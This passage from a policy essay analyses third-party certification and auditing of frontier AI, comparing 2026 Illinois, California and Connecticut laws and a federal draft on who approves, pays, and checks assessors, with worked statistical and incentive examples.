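There is a good case that the science can't yet support a pass/fail safety certificate for advanced AI. In October 2026 AISI wrote that rapid progress had outpaced several risk management practices. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards. If a certifier wrote a binding standard now, developers might spend years meeting tests that no longer measured the main dangers.

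Rare harms are hard to measure by testing, which supports this caution. Suppose a certifier wants to know whether a model gives dangerous help once in 100,000 prompts or half as often. Even 100,000 independent trials without a failure would raise the odds of the lower rate by a factor of only about 1.6. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

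But Kaur also rejects the view that safety tests are nearly worthless. Only 299 independent trials without a failure are needed to rule out a failure rate of 1%, and seven of the eight suites are large enough. Many of the mistakes that worry ordinary buyers, such as wrong figures in a summary or a leaked customer record, may be common enough to measure this way. A hospital could learn from such tests that a tool gets fewer than one summary in 1,000 seriously wrong, which it could not easily find out for itself.

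Limited certificates are worth having where their scope is enforceable and failures are frequent enough to measure. The main danger is that people will infer too much from them, as they did with the Swiss label for digital services. A certificate for a hospital's note-taking tool could state the tool's maximum error rate, the version tested and the date when the result expires. A certifier testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon could currently do little more than describe what its testers tried and how well the same methods revealed that ability in a model known to have it.

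## Who certifies, who pays and who checks the certifier

Even a narrow certificate for an AI system is only as reliable as the body that issues it. Auditors in Gujarat reported false readings, although they had the right instruments, until someone other than the plants they audited chose them, paid them and re-checked their work. In 2026, American legislators considered who should choose, pay and check AI certifiers, and reached very different answers.

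Most of their rules govern audits rather than certificates. An auditor reports whether a developer followed certain requirements, and nobody declares the model safe. But the same assessors would probably issue any future certificates, on much the same terms.

### What the new laws require

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. It requires yearly audits only of large developers of frontier models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It counts a developer as large if its group's revenue passed $500 million the year before, which exempts most of the start-ups NetChoice was worried about. New York's law requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under it, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026).

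In the Illinois audit, the auditor checks whether a developer has written and published its own plan for managing catastrophic risk and has followed it, but doesn't have to judge whether the plan is good enough. A developer could therefore get a clean report by promising little, or a critical one by falling short of an ambitious plan, which gives developers some reason to promise less.

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's SB 813 became law alongside a second bill, AB 1405. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), but nobody has to hire one. An earlier version would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of standard, a minimum for legal compliance and an advanced one for systems that went well beyond it. The final text, in CalMatters'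 *SB 813* (2026), has neither. Instead, each applicant for designation proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could judge the same system differently.

The second law, AB 1405, covers AI auditors more broadly. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering with the state, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a firm needs in order to comply with state law. A laboratory test of whether a model can help build a weapon probably falls outside that definition unless it is part of such an audit.

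Connecticut's HB 5222 comes closest to certification. It sets up a four-year pilot in which companies can earn seals of approval for AI products, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*. The consumer protection department may approve up to five assessors, and a policy institute will evaluate the results (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Fathom, which promotes this model, calls the pilot voluntary.

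The draft federal Great American AI Act comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The table compares it with the Illinois and California laws.

| | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Illinois (SB 315) | Great American AI Act (June draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers undergo assessment? | No | Yes, every year | Yes, twice a year |
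| Who approves assessors? | The state designates IVOs and registers auditors | Nobody | A federal centre licenses them |
| What may assessors see? | Whatever the client agrees to show | Everything reasonably necessary | Unredacted materials, staff and records |
| Who pays? | The client, but not according to the result | The developer, but not according to the result | The developer hires the assessor |
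| What does the public see? | Nothing, unless the client publishes it | A summary and a redacted report | Periodic totals across developers |
| What happens to a bad assessor? | It can lose its designation or registration | The law sets no penalty | It can lose its licence |

Anthropic also called for compulsory independent evaluation in a framework published in June 2026, and suggested exploring licences for evaluators, according to the Assembly committee's July analysis. Evaluators could have no financial interest in the developer. They would get access to its most capable models and full risk report, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. In an essay released alongside the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. He wanted a qualified third party to test models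 above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

None of the three measures in the table makes a developer wait for an assessor's approval before releasing a model, so they should delay adoption much less than medical device approval does. They are also unlikely to speed it up much. In Illinois every large developer will have an audit, so having one won't set any of them apart, although buyers could compare the published reports. California's agency must state prominently that it doesn't endorse any AI system, which limits the reassurance a supplier can draw from hiring a designated IVO.

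### Licensing and the supply of assessors

Licensing keeps careless assessors out, but it also reduces the number of assessments. Suppose ten firms can each assess 12 AI systems a year. Six are careful and pass 10% of bad systems, while four are careless and pass 60%. Suppliers submit 120 systems, of which 40 are bad. If the suppliers of bad systems know which firms are careless, they will all go to the careless four, and 24 bad systems will pass.

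If a licence excluded the four careless firms, the remaining firms could assess only 72 of the 120 systems. If those 72 were a fair sample, they would include 24 bad systems, of which two or three would pass. But 32 good systems would have to wait at least another year. Whether the delay is justified depends on how much harm a bad system does and whether suppliers can sell while they wait. They can if the seal is voluntary, so strict licensing would slow adoption only a little. Under a rule that banned sales without a certificate, the 32 good systems would stay off the market until they were certified.

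California's register is much weaker than a licence. An auditor has to supply its business details, the standards it uses and a description of its services of up to 500 words, but it doesn't have to pass an examination. The state can't charge more than it costs to run the scheme. These terms should keep out few honest firms, and probably few bad ones at first. The register is useful more for the duties that come with registration, such as keeping evidence for ten years, and for the threat of removal.

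An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for what the audit covers. This rule could be hard to meet in a young field, because many people who understand the most capable models have recently worked for one of the few companies that build them. Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after an audit. The final law forbids the individuals involved from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they can apply the day after they finish.

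Accountants can meet the law's requirements on independence and competence by following their profession's own standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids regulating the same firm twice and opens the market to large firms with trained staff. But the American Institute of CPAs wrote those standards, and it has had to warn about copied SOC 2 reports from firms that were supposed to follow them.

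Connecticut directly caps the number of assessors at five. This makes a pilot easier to supervise, but it excludes a sixth applicant however good it is. It also makes assessors harder to discipline. If all five are busy, suspending one removes a fifth of the capacity and delays suppliers that did nothing wrong, so the regulator will be tempted to issue another warning instead.

Illinois doesn't approve auditors. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, but the developer initially decides who qualifies. This is the quickest way to start audits. The federal draft would wait for a licensing system, and Virginia is waiting too. Its legislature has asked a commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, and may consider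 a bill in early 2027.

### The trade groups' objections

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups opposed AB 1405 partly because they considered AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They said the field lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for complex work. They wanted credentialed professionals who would keep clients' secrets and face consequences for misconduct. *Going pro* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute with no stake in the bill, also found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc.

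The Assembly committee replied that the letter was an argument for building a framework, since the obstacle seemed to be the lack of rules about who could audit and how. That fairly answers the complaint about conduct, and AB 1405 supplies many of the rules the groups asked for. But it doesn't answer the complaint about capacity. Registering auditors doesn't train new ones, and in July 2026 California still had no law requiring independent AI audits, so there was little guaranteed work to attract new firms. Illinois may do more to create an auditing profession by requiring developers to hire auditors.

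The Chamber also objected to the commission in the earlier version of SB 813. It argued that seven people couldn't have the expertise to oversee standards for every use of AI, including medicine, finance and transport, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The committee suggested adding staff or working groups. Legislators later dropped the commission and told the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

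The change addresses the concern about expertise but creates another problem, because developers will help shape the criteria for their own assessors. Involving competing developers should help a little, since each has a reason to object to a rule that favours another, but they may all still prefer an undemanding assessor. The Chamber's alternative also has a drawback, because a standard that takes several years to agree could describe models that nobody uses any more.

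TechNet's main complaint was duplication. Connecticut and Ohio were developing similar schemes from different assumptions, and a national firm might face several incompatible definitions of best practice. The final California law directs the agency to follow existing standards where practicable and to accept audits done for similar requirements. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law instead, if that law includes equivalent audits. If officials use these powers, one audit could serve several states. But nothing forces officials to agree, and experience with FedRAMP suggests that even agencies of the same government can be slow to rely on each other's assessments.

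### Who pays

Illinois and California both let the developer pay its assessor but forbid any payment that depends on the result. This bars developers from paying extra for a favorable result, but assessors still have an interest in being hired again.

Suppose an assessor earns 200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the work for five more years. If a critical report makes it 30 percentage points more likely to lose that client, writing one costs it 300,000 on average. Suppose also that its licence is worth 4 million and that the state has a 5% chance of catching a lenient report and cancelling the licence. A lenient report then costs 200,000 on average, so the assessor loses less by being lenient, even though its fee is the same either way. If re-checks raised the chance of detection to 20%, a lenient report would cost 800,000 on average, more than a critical one.

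The developer can also influence an assessment by paying for the tools. If a small non-profit can't afford the computing it needs to test an advanced model, it may accept free use of the model from the developer. This could make the assessment much more thorough, but the developer could refuse to help next time. Neither state's ban on result-based payment would clearly prevent this. It would be safer if the money came from a fund that the developer had to contribute to but didn't control.

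Anthropic's June framework mentions government money or pooled funding for this reason. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, has a more complete plan. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, fund them with fees from AI companies, and assign an auditor to each job. Developers would no longer choose or directly pay their auditors.

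This resembles the reform that worked in Gujarat, and it would also end the kind of shopping around that inflated credit ratings. An auditor who knows about cybersecurity may know little about biology, so the clearinghouse could draw lots among the firms qualified in each subject, provided there was more than one such firm.

The weak point is that joining would be voluntary. Suppose ten large developers take part, each assessment costs 2 million, re-checking a fifth of the work adds 0.4 million per developer, and the developers split the clearinghouse's running cost of 6 million a year equally. Each developer pays 3 million, or 0.6% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold. If seven leave, the other three pay 4.4 million each. The seven would probably include those that expect the worst reports, and they could go back to choosing their own auditors.

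Compulsory fees would solve this. Illinois already charges large developers a share of what the state spends on running its law, so adding a pooled fund for auditors would be a fairly small step. Taxpayers could pay instead, but the budget would depend on each year's politics.

The Federation presents its plan partly as a response to Supreme Court decisions that, in its view, have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. It wants private auditors to do the technical work under government oversight. But a clearinghouse that accredits auditors and assigns their work would have great power over them and face the same political pressure as any other federal body. An administration that disliked an auditor's findings could have the clearinghouse stop sending that auditor work. Assigning audits by a published lottery would make this harder to hide.

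### What assessors see, and what everyone else learns

Independent auditors can still miss important problems if they see too little, as TÜV Rheinland did with PIP's implants. California gives IVOs no right to see anything, but AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe important gaps in the evidence or access. This is useful to a board or to a large customer that asks for the report, though the auditor is only required to give the report to the client.

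An auditor in Illinois may see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including full versions of documents that the public sees only in part. The developer can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect valuable secrets but make an audit harder to check later, because the auditor may not have kept the evidence behind its conclusions.

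People outside the company see even less. A public report that explained how to bypass a model's safeguards could increase the danger the audit was meant to reduce, so a developer may have good reason to remove some evidence. But the more it removes, the more readers have to trust the auditor's judgement, and they can't tell how another auditor would have interpreted the same evidence.

Illinois lets a developer redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger public safety, cybersecurity or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why. Even state officials who ask for the audit report may get a redacted copy. The federal draft is better on this point because the licensed IVO would see unredacted material and a federal centre would receive and review the results. A second expert reader could then confirm that the published summary was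 fair without releasing the evidence.

Another partial remedy, proposed in Anthropic's June framework, is to have the evaluator publish an opinion on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. Evaluators would also be free to publish concerns about the developer's conduct during the review. Readers still couldn't see the evidence, but they would know if the evaluator thought the public version was misleading.

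An assessor that depends on access may hesitate to use this freedom. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, accepts that this tension is worrying but says Redwood could survive losing its official relationships with developers. A firm whose only business is auditing three or four AI companies probably couldn't. A legal right of access, like the one in Illinois, weakens the threat of losing access, though a developer there can still hire a different auditor the following year.

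Even with better access and funding, an audit can miss serious harms if its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential mechanisms of risk or neglect the harms that affect people most. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as a danger that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An auditor could do excellent work under that law without examining a hiring system that rejects thousands of qualified applicants. The Federation's clearinghouse deals with the auditor's funding and independence, but someone would still have to decide what each audit should cover.

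### Catching a bad assessor

Transparency Coalition argues that auditors risk their reputations, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the failed energy company Enron. That example may not be typical, since TRUSTe and the big credit rating agencies survived their failures.

California has the most detailed state rules on misconduct. Anyone can report a registered auditor through a state website, and the auditor can't punish employees who do so. The state may investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. When the agency sets its rules for suspending IVOs, it must also consider matters such as conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses.

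Enforcement of these rules mostly depends on complaints. An insider may report a forged document, but a tired auditor who checked too little seldom leaves anything to report, and the client has no reason to complain about leniency. Illinois has even less oversight of auditors. The state can fine a developer that fails to get an audit, but its law sets no penalty for an auditor that does a poor one. An injured party would have to rely on other law, as the women with PIP implants did.

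Routine re-checks would find more. The federal draft would have its centre evaluate AI systems as well as license IVOs, so the same staff could repeat part of an IVO's work without warning. Neither California nor Illinois requires such re-checks. Repeating all of an IVO's work would be expensive, but an inspector could re-run a random selection of tests or ask a second team to grade the same evidence. Large disagreements would show where to investigate, but not which team was right.

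### Seals for better systems

Re-checks matter most for a voluntary seal such as Connecticut's, because the seal is useful to buyers only if weak systems fail to get it. If weak systems also pass, buyers learn from the seal only which suppliers applied. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the advanced tier in the earlier SB 813 because it would give developers who exceeded the minimum a credible way to show it, but the tier would have done so only if systems that only met the minimum failed to qualify.

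An assessor that passes 95% of applicants may be lax, or its standard may be so well known that weak suppliers don't apply. To find out which, a state could submit deliberately flawed systems under an ordinary company's name. If the assessor passed three out of ten, its false-pass rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, too wide a range to justify much. Thirty passes out of 100 would narrow the range to about 21% to 40%. Making a hundred convincing fakes would be expensive, but flawed versions of a few real products, made with their makers' help, might be enough to catch an assessor that passed nearly everything.

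Connecticut's pilot would be a good place to try this. It has few assessors and already has an evaluator, and suppliers can sell their products while they wait for a seal. The state would also need to record which applicants failed or withdrew. If it published only the successful ones, neither buyers nor the evaluator could tell whether the seal was hard or easy to get.
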